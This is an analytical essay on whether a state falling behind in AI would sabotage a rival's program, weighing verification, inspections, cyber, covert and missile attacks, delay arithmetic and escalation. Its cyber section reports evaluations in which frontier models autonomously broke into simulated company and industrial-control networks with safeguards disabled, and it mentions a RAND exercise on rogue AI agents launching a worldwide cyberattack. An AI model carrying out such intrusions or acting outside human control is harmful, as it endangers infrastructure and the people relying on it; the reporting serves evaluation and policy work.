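*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train an AI model underwater on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Few companies can make the pressure vessels, and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions, so other governments would have a good chance of noticing the construction. Underwater microphones and drones could help them find the finished site.

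Hiding a data center underground would be more practical, because technicians could reach the hardware. A state could use an old mine, generate its own power, and pass off the digging as ordinary mining or civil engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that this would work for frontier AI, since the data centers are so large and give off so much heat.

They are probably right about the largest sites. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. It would be more useful for a secret project that needed less computing power, or for breaking an agreement that had closed the large sites. At present, Chinese intelligence has little trouble finding the main American data centers, but it is much harder to know what the computers inside them are doing.

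### What stays inside the lab

The same chips can train a new model, run thousands of AI systems that do research, or answer customers' questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show outsiders who uses it or how much. AI companies rent capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and sometimes keep the arrangement secret.

Algorithmic advances are even harder to see. A better training method may exist only in a few pages of code and in the heads of the people who wrote it, and it changes nothing a satellite can photograph. Outsiders can't test unreleased models either. METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data to judge how fast the company was moving, and a foreign government would have to steal comparable information.

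Arnold's criticism of MAIM centers on whether each state could tell when the other was close to the threshold for sabotage, as MAIM requires. He sees four obstacles to this.

The most basic problem is that governments may be watching the wrong things. MAIM relies heavily on tracking computing power, chips and data centers, but progress may come from new algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it credited better algorithms for much of the model's low cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. Counting chips can also cause false alarms. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

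R1 is good evidence that one country can misjudge another's efficiency. It is weaker evidence that a lagging state could miss a decisive breakthrough, because R1 did not put China ahead, and DeepSeek published the model instead of hiding it.

Progress could also come in bursts too short for spies to detect and confirm. A frightened government would then have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking based on what it knew. It might expect its rival to attack for the same reason, which would give it a motive to attack first.

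Arnold also points out that a government would have to watch many places. At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, often at several sites. China probably still has the easier task, because security at American labs is poor and an authoritarian government can do more to keep foreign spies out of its own labs. The Americans can learn something from the models that Chinese companies release openly, which anyone can examine.

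Finally, he objects that spying can itself cause a crisis. A spy who learns how close a lab is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the leader can't tell monitoring from theft. The leader would have good reason to tighten security and to spread false reports that its work was going badly.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but answer Arnold as they answer the RAND critics, saying that the race would create these dangers even without MAIM. That may be so, but it doesn't show that a government would get the information it needs in time for the threat to work.

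MAIM's graduated responses make a mistake less serious, because ruining a harmless training run does far less damage than starting a war over it. But that also means a rational state would act on weaker evidence, so MAIM could lead to more mistakes than a threat of war would.

### Would seeing more prevent an attack?

Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI. Her essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations frighten another that can't tell what they are for. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects a similar period before AGI. She would rather see AGI arrive quickly and in the open than after decades in which each side guesses at the other's progress.

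Her argument assumes a fair amount of openness. Companies would keep their code and data private, but governments and competitors could follow published test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of capability. She recognizes that a state might gain by hiding its progress while its rival was open, and suggests moving toward openness in small steps that each side can verify. Such steps might work for computing power. But the missing information is mostly about unreleased models and research methods, which a worried leader would be slowest to share.

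Kreps also wrote in 2025 that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away, which would leave lagging states guessing at the leader's progress for a very long time. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, the dangerous period will be shorter, but governments will have less time to learn how to assess each other.

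The early Cold War does not clearly support her view. Ignorance contributed to several crises, but none of them became a preventive war. If Bas and Coe are right about Truman, the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program partly because it did not know how far the program had got.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which states don't know which shifts in power are coming. They have to estimate these shifts from their own and their adversary's past and present capabilities, and they update the estimates over time. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than the standard models predict.

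Openness can also make an attack easier to carry out, as Mueller warns. An inspector who has counted the chips at a site, for example, has probably also seen where its power and cooling come from.

Whether visibility makes an attack less likely depends largely on whether the leader can still stop. In Debs and Monteiro's game, visibility prevents war because the rising state can decide not to invest. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, the program continues regardless, so a rival that can see it clearly mainly learns when to strike. The United States today falls between these cases. Its government could order a halt, but several companies are competing, and none of them wants to stop alone. If Chinese leaders concluded that nobody in Washington would restrain the companies, better information about the companies' progress would be more likely to cause an attack than to prevent one.

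The effect of openness also depends on what it reveals. If the leader is far from a breakthrough, or if the breakthrough would add little to the leader's military power, openness would calm a lagging state that had feared otherwise.

### Why inspections would expose other secrets

Inspections could in principle settle many of these doubts, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so that access would reveal much that is unrelated to the agreement.

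Nuclear technology is easier to inspect on both counts. Its facilities are specialized, and an inspector who visits a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. To check a powerful AI model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government uses it. A rival could use that information to find military weaknesses or copy valuable products. Vaynman and Volpe think states will usually decide the risk is too great, even when both would gain from restraint.

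Kreps's less intrusive measures, such as tracking computing power and measuring energy use, avoid most of this problem because they don't reveal what the computers are doing. For the same reason, they can't show whether a lab is close to automating its research.

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies make military AI easier to recognize. They could run it on separate hardware and isolated networks, or build in markers that civilian systems lack. Something similar happened with rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel, so outsiders could easily tell them apart.

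This would help a rival count AI-enabled weapons, but it would do less to ease the fear of a sudden breakthrough. A company could automate its research with an ordinary commercial model and ordinary computers long before any army used the results. Vaynman and Volpe are less worried about this because they expect commercial incentives to keep major breakthroughs fairly public. So far companies have announced most of their advances, but often only after months of internal use, when a lagging state would most want to know about them.

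If Chinese inspectors could examine an American lab thoroughly enough to see how far it had got, they would probably also learn how to catch up with it. That might reassure China, since a state that can copy the leader has less reason to attack, but the United States would lose much of the lead it was trying to protect.

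## Whether an attack would set the leader back

Even if a lagging state sees the danger in time, it gains nothing by attacking unless the attack works. The leader has money, engineers and backups, so most attacks would delay its AI program rather than end it. The lagging state has to judge how long the delay would last and whether it could use that time.

### How long a delay has to be

A calculation with invented figures gives a sense of scale. Say that AI is about to cut the lagging state's chance of winning a war from 50 to 10 percent, and that its share of the benefits each year matches that chance. A successful attack postpones the fall by two years. With d at 0.9, those two years carry 10 and 9 percent of the total weight, so success is worth

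0.4 × (0.10 + 0.09) = 0.076.

If the attack has an even chance of success, its expected gain is half of that, or 0.038. The lagging state loses 0.01 directly by attacking and runs a 5 percent risk of starting a war in which it would lose 0.5, half of everything at stake. The risk of war adds an expected loss of 0.025, which brings the total to 0.035, slightly less than the expected gain. The table gives the results for other delays and for a 10 percent risk of war.

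| Length of delay | Average gain at even odds | Net gain at 5% risk of war | Net gain at 10% risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.010 | −0.025 | −0.050 |
| One year | 0.020 | −0.015 | −0.040 |
| Two years | 0.038 | +0.003 | −0.022 |
| Four years | 0.069 | +0.034 | +0.009 |
| The fall never comes | 0.200 | +0.165 | +0.140 |

To break even, the attack has to delay the leader by about 22 months if the risk of war is 5 percent, and by about 3.4 years if it is 10 percent. Delaney's forecast defined success as a delay of six months or more. On these figures, a six-month delay would just offset the direct cost of the attack, so the attack would break even only if it carried no risk of war.

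In the bottom row, the lagging state uses the delay to catch up for good. A seven-month halt in all American work would erase China's average lag in models if Chinese work continued at the same pace. But the United States would still have far more chips and might pull ahead again, and Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from during the halt. A real delay would probably be worth something between simple postponement and catching up. Those two values are so far apart that a government's guess about where the delay would fall between them could decide whether it attacks.

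Attacking early is worth less. If the fall is still a year away, the same two-year delay is worth 0.034 at even odds, slightly less than the expected loss from attacking. The best time to attack is therefore just before the breakthrough, but outsiders will find it hard to tell when that is. The lagging state could attack again when the delay ran out, but three attacks with a 5 percent risk each carry a combined risk of about 14 percent, and the leader would be better prepared each time.

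### What would survive

| Kind of attack | What it can damage | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Files, training runs, sometimes equipment | Nearly all chips, offline copies of the weights, staff, know-how |
| Covert damage at a site | Equipment that the site needs to run | Most of its chips, all other sites, weights, staff, know-how |
| Missile strike on data centers | Chips and buildings | Chips elsewhere, copies of the weights elsewhere, most staff, know-how |
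| Missile strike on power supply | Electricity for one or more sites | The chips, which stand idle, and everything else |
| Strike on chip factories | Future chips, and the tools and workers that make them | Every chip already installed, weights, AI researchers, know-how |

Only a very large attack would destroy most of the leader's chips. Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the two figures use comparable units, the largest site holds 5 or 6 percent of the total. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power. If that is right, an attacker would have to destroy eight-ninths of the American total to bring the two countries level.

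Frontier training is more concentrated than these totals suggest. It needs huge clusters of chips with a great deal of power and cooling, as Brookings points out, and few sites have them. Losing one site could ruin a training run. But Wildeford and Delaney note that a company can move training to another site, and that developers are getting better at spreading it over several. The other American labs would also carry on, and the best of them are probably only months behind the one attacked.

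Strikes on the power supply do the least lasting harm to the program, since work can resume once the electricity returns. But they could do a lot of harm elsewhere. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that the US government and critical infrastructure are becoming so dependent on AI that disruption at data centers could spread to other vital systems. That wider damage would give the leader more reason to retaliate and would not delay its research any longer.

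### Cyberattack

AI is making cyberattacks cheaper and easier. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence of this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it did not contain a weak path for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.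 As recently as April, the best model AISI had tested completed a much easier network in only three of ten attempts.

The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A frontier lab has defenders who would notice at least some intrusions.

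GPT-6 Astra also did less well against real software and hardware. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved none of the challenges in the top class and 39 percent of those rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify for that rating by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

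Breaking into a lab's network does not by itself cause a long delay. Labs save copies of a model at intervals during training, so an attacker who openly wrecks a run may destroy only the work done since the last good copy. Quiet corruption could cause a longer delay, because the lab might keep training for weeks before noticing and would then have to work out which copies to trust. Physical damage would probably cause the longest delay, and there is some sign that AI could help with that too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs physical equipment, in three of ten tries.

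Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known cyberattack that did physical damage. It came to light in 2010, after breaking about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges that Iran had installed to enrich uranium at Natanz. American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's program by 18 months to two years. Many outside analysts thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran soon replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. The 22 months in the example is near the top of the officials' range. The United States should be able to recover faster than Iran, which was under sanctions that made spare parts hard to buy.

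The lagging state would also be attacking with weaker AI than the leader has for defense. In 2025, AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though AISI does not conclude from this that open-weight models will match the latest jumps. Z.AI's rough match for Mythos Preview suggested that Chinese companies are about five months behind. If that gap holds, they will have something like GPT-6.2 Astra by around April 2027, when American labs would presumably have better models for defense.

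It isn't clear how much those models would help. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, and by late September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

### Covert damage

A state can also do damage through agents on the ground or through the companies that supply a data center. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues that American sites are badly exposed to such attacks, partly because they rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* gives Harris and Harris's most alarming estimate, that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center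 for six months to a year.

The Harrises redacted the details, so outsiders can't check the figure, and it covers only one site. In the example, stopping the whole American program for a year would not justify an attack. But the Harrises expect China to slow its deliveries of replacement parts if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. Slower deliveries would prolong the effect of any sabotage, and China could slow them without attacking anything.

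In one scenario, China first steals what it needs to build the same system, then quietly sabotages the American lab while its own companies finish the work. This plan comes closest to the bottom row of the table, because China would use the delay to overtake the leader. It depends on Chinese companies having enough chips to finish.

### Missile and drone strikes

Iran's drone strikes on March 1, 2026 were the first real test of what a military attack does to large data centers. They hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain when a drone came down nearby. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes damaged buildings and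 cut power, and that AWS told customers firefighting had also caused water damage.

Repairs took longer than AWS expected. After more drone and missile strikes, the company estimated in the spring that repairs would take months. In mid-September it said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centers designed to fail independently. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, and it was still replacing equipment, with no completion date (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

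A few drones had disabled expensive sites for more than six months. But most customers had moved to other regions by then, and AWS's revenue was running at a record $169 billion a year. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so losing a $2 billion data center would equal less than 1 percent of that. An AI lab might find it harder to move than an ordinary cloud customer would, because spare computing power is scarce and a large training run needs a lot of it in one place. The lab would probably have to take chips away from paying users.

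The strikes also took place during a war, on sites close to Iran. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Iran later threatened but did not attack a $30 billion data center in the UAE that belongs to Stargate, a project to build computing capacity for OpenAI.

Attacks on nuclear programs have a longer record. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A leaked early intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon soon claimed it was one to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran might have moved before the strikes. The United States began bombing Iran again in February 2026.

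Like that uranium, the weights of a frontier model take a long time to produce, but the owner can easily move them and use them at a new site. They are even harder to destroy than the uranium, because the owner can make copies.

An attack can also make the victim try harder. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret program to enrich uranium. An attack on American data centers might persuade Congress to fund the national superintelligence project that some of its advisers already want. But Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor in Syria seems to have ended the Syrian program. Syria had depended on North Korean help and never rebuilt the reactor. Delays seem to last longest when the victim can't replace what it lost without outside help. The United States could replace most parts of its AI program, but it would have trouble replacing the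 factories that make its chips.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Harris and Harris note that most manufacturing and packaging of AI chips takes place in Taiwan. (Packaging joins a finished chip to its memory and other parts.) New factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began large-scale production in late 2024. Destroying the Taiwanese factories could therefore restrict the supply of new chips for longer than the 22 months in the example.

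But the effects would come slowly, because every chip already installed would keep working. If American computing power stopped growing when it was nine times China's, and China's grew by 50% a year, China would need more than five years to catch up. American computing power might also keep growing. Somala and Bye estimate that Nvidia could lose 90% of its output and still produce 2.5 times as much computing power as Huawei.

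An attack on the chip factories would set the leader back most if its power grew over many years as it added chips. It would do little against an intelligence explosion that ran on chips the leader already had. If superintelligence were a year away, most of the chips needed to build it would probably be in American data centers already.

China would also be attacking Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory, and an industry its own companies use. It might prefer a blockade, which could stop exports and leave the factories standing. Either action would carry a risk of war far above the 5 percent in the example. If the factories do stop, the cause seems more likely to be a war over Taiwan itself than a Chinese attempt to slow American AI.

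### Hardening and dispersal

The leader can shorten any delay by preparing for it. Such preparation is part of the Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed for RAND in April 2026, which puts avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. Under this strategy, the United States would also develop ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival might gain from AI. These matter because the leader could lose its advantage in some fields even if nobody attacked its data centers.

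In the example, slightly better protection would be enough to deter a state that wanted only a two-year delay. If its chance of success fell from 50 to 45 percent, the expected benefit would be 0.034, too little to justify the attack. But a lagging state that expected to use the delay to catch up for good would still gain on average by attacking with only a 9 percent chance of success. Resilience can therefore deter a state that hopes to buy a little time much more easily than one that thinks its future depends on stopping the program.

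The Gulf strikes show that backups have to be far apart to survive an attack. AWS customers who spread their data across several zones in one region had protected themselves against ordinary failures, but the strikes damaged more than one zone at once. Some customers lost data permanently, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. A lab could keep copies of its weights on several continents, though each copy would give spies another chance to steal them. Dispersing the chips is harder, because they have to exchange results constantly during training and distance slows that exchange.

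Some governments are considering stronger buildings. The UAE has been looking at underground data centers since the strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. MAIM's supporters instead want data centers at remote sites that a rival can still attack.

A data center that keeps out every spy and hacker could still be vulnerable to a missile. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that could use proven technology, including links that carry data in only one direction, to protect models from the most capable governments. These facilities are meant to prevent theft and tampering, and they are designed mainly for running finished models rather than training new ones.

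Most companies are not building to this standard. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that new AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Power shortages and slow permits in the West will also push many of them to other countries, where they will be more exposed. Adding security later costs more than designing it in from the start, so weaknesses in the sites companies build now may last for years.

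### If only missiles would work

If better cyber defense stopped a lagging state from quietly disrupting the leader's program, that state would have to choose between accepting the power shift and using missiles, which Wildeford and Delaney expect to be more likely to escalate. This is partly why Delaney is reluctant to have labs pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

How serious the problem is depends on how much the lagging state values a delay. In the example, even if missiles were certain to delay its fall by two years, they would be worth using only if the risk of war were below about 13 percent. A missile strike on American soil would almost certainly carry a higher risk, so the lagging state would do better to do nothing, and good cyber defense would have prevented an attack. If the state expected the delay to save it from the fall for good, however, missiles would make sense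 at any risk of war up to 78 percent. Keeping the state out of the leader's networks could then turn a campaign of sabotage into a war.

The leader might also become safe from hackers long before it was safe from missiles. A lab can fix faulty software in days, while moving a large data center underground takes years. For now, AISI's results and Chismon's warning both suggest that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. While that lasts, a lagging state will be able to use cyberattacks instead of missiles, but the leader's models will also remain easier to steal.

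## What retaliation and escalation would cost the attacker

Breaking into a hardened network can now cost very little, as GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 test runs showed. The larger losses from attacking an AI program come afterwards and depend mostly on how the leader responds.

An attack uses up money, weapons, agents and hidden access. The leader may respond by attacking the attacker's own AI program, and the fighting may grow into a wider war, possibly a nuclear one. The attacker may also lose trade with the leader and its allies, and it will probably lose access to the models and chips it was hoping to copy or buy.

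The table gives invented figures for these parts of the attacker's loss, as shares of everything at stake. In a wider war, the attacker would again lose half. The attacker bears the loss from the operation itself whatever happens, but bears the rest only if the leader blames it for the attack.

| Cost to the attacker | Quiet cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.001 | 0.005 |
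| Retaliation in kind | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Lost trade | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Lost access to technology | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Risk of wider war | 0.010 (2% risk) | 0.150 (30% risk) |
| Chance that the leader blames the attacker | 40% | 100% |
| Expected total | 0.025 | 0.245 |

In the earlier example, an even chance of delaying the leader by two years was worth 0.038, so the quiet attack is rational. Even if the missile strike were certain to cause that delay, it would not be rational, because the delay would be worth 0.076 and the attacker's losses, excluding those from war, come to 0.095. The strike is rational only if the lagging state expects something close to permanent relief, which was worth 0.40.

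The risk of war accounts for most of what the attacker stands to lose from the missile strike but only about a sixth of what it stands to lose from the quiet attack, where lost trade and lost access matter more. The attacker might not lose much trade, though, because cutting it off would hurt the leader too. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and the two governments later agreed to a truce. Sanctions would hurt China more if American allies joined in, but Washington would first have to convince them that China was responsible, perhaps by revealing how its spies knew.

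### Protecting the program

In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways a leader can discourage an attack into three groups: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

The leader can make an attack less likely to succeed by intercepting it, hiding its sites, hardening them, or spreading the program out so that no single loss is fatal. Hardening differs by target, since concrete won't stop a hacker and people at risk of assassination need more than better software. Mueller includes researchers and even investors among the people a rival might attack or intimidate.

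Protection doesn't depend on the attacker believing any threat or promise, because the defenses are already there. But the leader has to pay for them whether or not anyone attacks, and some of them slow its own research. A rival can also look for whatever the leader has left unprotected.

Protection deters poorly when an attacker risks little by trying. If a state loses 0.001 by making an attempt and values a two-year delay at 0.076, it should try even with a 2 percent chance of success, as long as it expects to escape blame. A failed hack may lose it only some time and a piece of malware, whereas a failed conventional invasion loses an army.

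The leader could also strike the rival's means of attack before the rival uses them. Mueller calls this preempting, but his description also covers preventive attacks. Between the United States and China, such a strike could start the war it was meant to avert.

### Threatening retaliation

Unlike an invasion, an attack by hackers, agents or missiles puts few of the attacker's soldiers in danger, so the leader would have to punish the attacking state itself. For the United States, punishment might be cheaper than protecting everything, since the country already pays for armed forces designed to fight China.

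The obvious punishment is an attack on the lagging state's AI program, but Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly give up its own program to stop the leader's more advanced one. Suppose China stops the American program and the United States stops China's in return. In the one-year example, China would still achieve its aim of keeping its chance of winning a war near 50 percent instead of letting it fall to 10. China would lose the economic benefits of its own AI, but it might accept that to avoid a much larger loss of power.

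This argument works only if the first attack cripples the leader. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power. If China destroyed a ninth of the American chips and the United States destroyed the same amount in return, China would have none left and the United States would still have eight-ninths of its own. Retaliation in kind could therefore deter small attacks on data centers quite well, as long as the leader knew who had attacked.

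To deter a crippling attack, the leader has to threaten targets other than AI, but the attacker may doubt that the leader would carry out those threats. Nuclear weapons partly solve this problem, because even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening. Mueller thinks the American arsenal does much to discourage large attacks, since crippling the American AI industry by force would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. But some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, and he doubts that even the defender knows in advance which attacks those are.

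The leading state can make smaller threats more believable by publicly committing to them, so that backing down would be embarrassing. It can also announce exactly what would trigger retaliation, though a rival may then feel safe doing anything just short of that. But political leaders dislike binding themselves, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. The most believable penalties are those a government would want to impose anyway, which probably include cutting an attacker off from American models.

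### Identifying the attacker

No state could bomb American data centers anonymously. American sensors would detect the attack, and very few countries have the means to carry one out. But a state could hide its role in a cyberattack or a fire at a substation, and if it expected to stay hidden, it would have little reason to fear retaliation.

AI may make it easier for an attacker to hide its identity. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's coding style, communications and operating methods. The attacker might then escape blame, or the leader might punish the wrong country.

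Governments may also struggle to tell an attack from an accident. Fearon expects advanced AI to be used in so many military systems that commanders won't know whether a failure is their own fault or an enemy's work. He thinks this could slightly favor peace if both sides were affected, because neither could trust its own forces to carry out a complicated plan. A state considering a missile strike on data centers would have the same doubts about its missiles.

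Deniable attacks may also achieve less. In the example, a quiet attack with a 50 percent chance of delaying the leader by one year would be worth 0.020, less than the expected loss of 0.025. The attack would be worthwhile only if the chance of blame were below about 32 percent. For a two-year delay, the limit is about 62 percent. A leader could therefore deter many quiet attacks by getting better at identifying attackers, without building new weapons. Mueller thinks this ability is clearly worth having, partly because it doesn't threaten anyone who leaves the leader alone.

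Some kinds of sabotage work only if the target knows about them. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have planted malicious code in an American model, whether or not it had, so that the Americans would be afraid to use the model in weapons. This would require almost no resources, but China would have to take responsibility for it.

A government might even blame a rival for an attack that no government launched. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to diagnose the situation and recommend a response to the president, and a key need was to establish who was behind the attack. In a real crisis, a state that had attacked nobody might have trouble proving that an AI had acted alone.

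### Reassuring the rival

Even severe harm from retaliation and escalation doesn't deter a state that thinks peace will be worse. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, which went to war with the United States out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. The leading state may therefore have to offer a better peace as well as make an attack more harmful to the attacker.

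The leader could develop some AI jointly with its rival, exchange technology, or be more open about its plans. Even an international project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain it. The leader could also leave its data centers open to attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

Reputations change slowly, and Mueller expects a suspicious government to judge the leader by its actions more than its words. A country racing toward AGI will find it hard to look harmless, but slowing down might not change many minds either. The leader's vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could hurt the leader enough to stop it from misbehaving. The United States would find it hard to make itself that vulnerable even if it wanted to, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts, and belongs mostly to private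 companies.

The three approaches also conflict with each other. The leader can't both fully protect its data centers and leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. The forces it needs for retaliation could also carry out a first strike, so they may frighten the rival they are supposed to deter. An attack on the rival's weapons would undo most efforts at reassurance.

MAIM's supporters want data centers built far from cities, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians and so be less likely to lead to war. For the same reason, a remote site makes an attack less risky for the attacker. Mueller notes that putting possible targets near civilians is one way to make retaliation more believable. This could help deter an attack, but it would put the leader's own people at risk and make the outcome much worse if deterrence failed.

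Some measures cause little conflict. Backup copies and spare capacity make an attack less useful without giving the leader much new offensive power, though they cost money and reduce efficiency. Mueller also wants the United States and China to look for shared interests in reducing AI risks. Such talks might make peace only slightly more attractive to Beijing, but they would not weaken American defenses.

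### Would a limited strike stay limited?

Katzke and Futerman's case for a limited attack depends on the fighting staying limited, and so does the graduated sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja defend. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would count on that.

Nuclear powers have sometimes kept their conflicts limited. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones, hitting air bases on both sides, and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. The next month Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones it had smuggled deep into Russia to destroy bombers at several airfields. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

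An attack on an AI program would be harder to contain than the fighting between India and Pakistan. India wanted to punish Pakistan for a terrorist attack and could stop once it felt it had. A state that wants to keep a rival's AI program from advancing may have to attack again whenever the rival rebuilds. Knowing this, the leading state would have a strong reason to destroy the attacker's weapons or seek a wider victory before the next attack. The Ukrainian case offers limited reassurance because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a major war.

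The choice of weapon also affects the risk of nuclear escalation. Nearly all the Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland were built to carry nuclear warheads, and sensors can't detect what kind of warhead a missile in flight is carrying. An American president might have less than half an hour to decide whether a strike on data centers was the start of a nuclear attack. Smuggled drones would avoid this particular danger.

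The leader's AI program is so large that it would be hard to make an attack both limited and useful. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hitting only the few sites that can train frontier models might not delay the leader for long, and a larger campaign would look more like general war.

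Delaney adds that an attack might seem more aggressive than the attacker intended, because AI is so closely tied to economic and military power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, for example, all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. An American general who lost some of those services might reasonably suspect that China was preparing a wider war.

The most extreme attack Delaney lists is a nuclear explosion high above the United States. Its electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids across much of the country. He thinks a few such explosions could set AI back by years, and that the United States probably couldn't intercept every missile if China launched several. The United States would have lost much of its electricity to a nuclear weapon, and people would die as hospitals and water systems failed, even if the attacker called the attack limited because the blast destroyed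 no city.

In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Keay and Peters (2026) describe Azure Dragon, an exercise about a war over Taiwan. They conclude that intense conventional fighting could lead to limited nuclear war, and that such a war could remain limited, though only under narrow and fragile conditions. This gives some support to the view that escalation can stop short of catastrophe. But the exercise was not about AI, and both sides may find it easier to compromise over an island than over a technology they think will decide which of them survives.

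How much this disagreement matters depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. With the figures in the table, a missile strike that permanently saved the lagging state from decline would be worthwhile if the risk of wider war were below 61 percent. If the state would lose nine-tenths of what was at stake in a wider war, instead of half, the limit would be 34 percent. A desperate government might still persuade itself that the risk was below 34 percent.

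*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three ways that AGI might lead to preventive war and judges the chance low in absolute terms. It argues that a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a state with a monopoly might expect its AI to protect it from retaliation.

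### What players do in exercises

Researchers have no real case to study, so they run exercises. The largest set is from RAND, where researcher Rich Girven reports 52 runs over a year, each lasting about two hours and using one of nine AGI crisis scenarios. Players spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours on them. The exercises are enough to reveal problems that officials tend to overlook, but an average of fewer than six runs per scenario is too few to estimate how often a crisis would lead to war.

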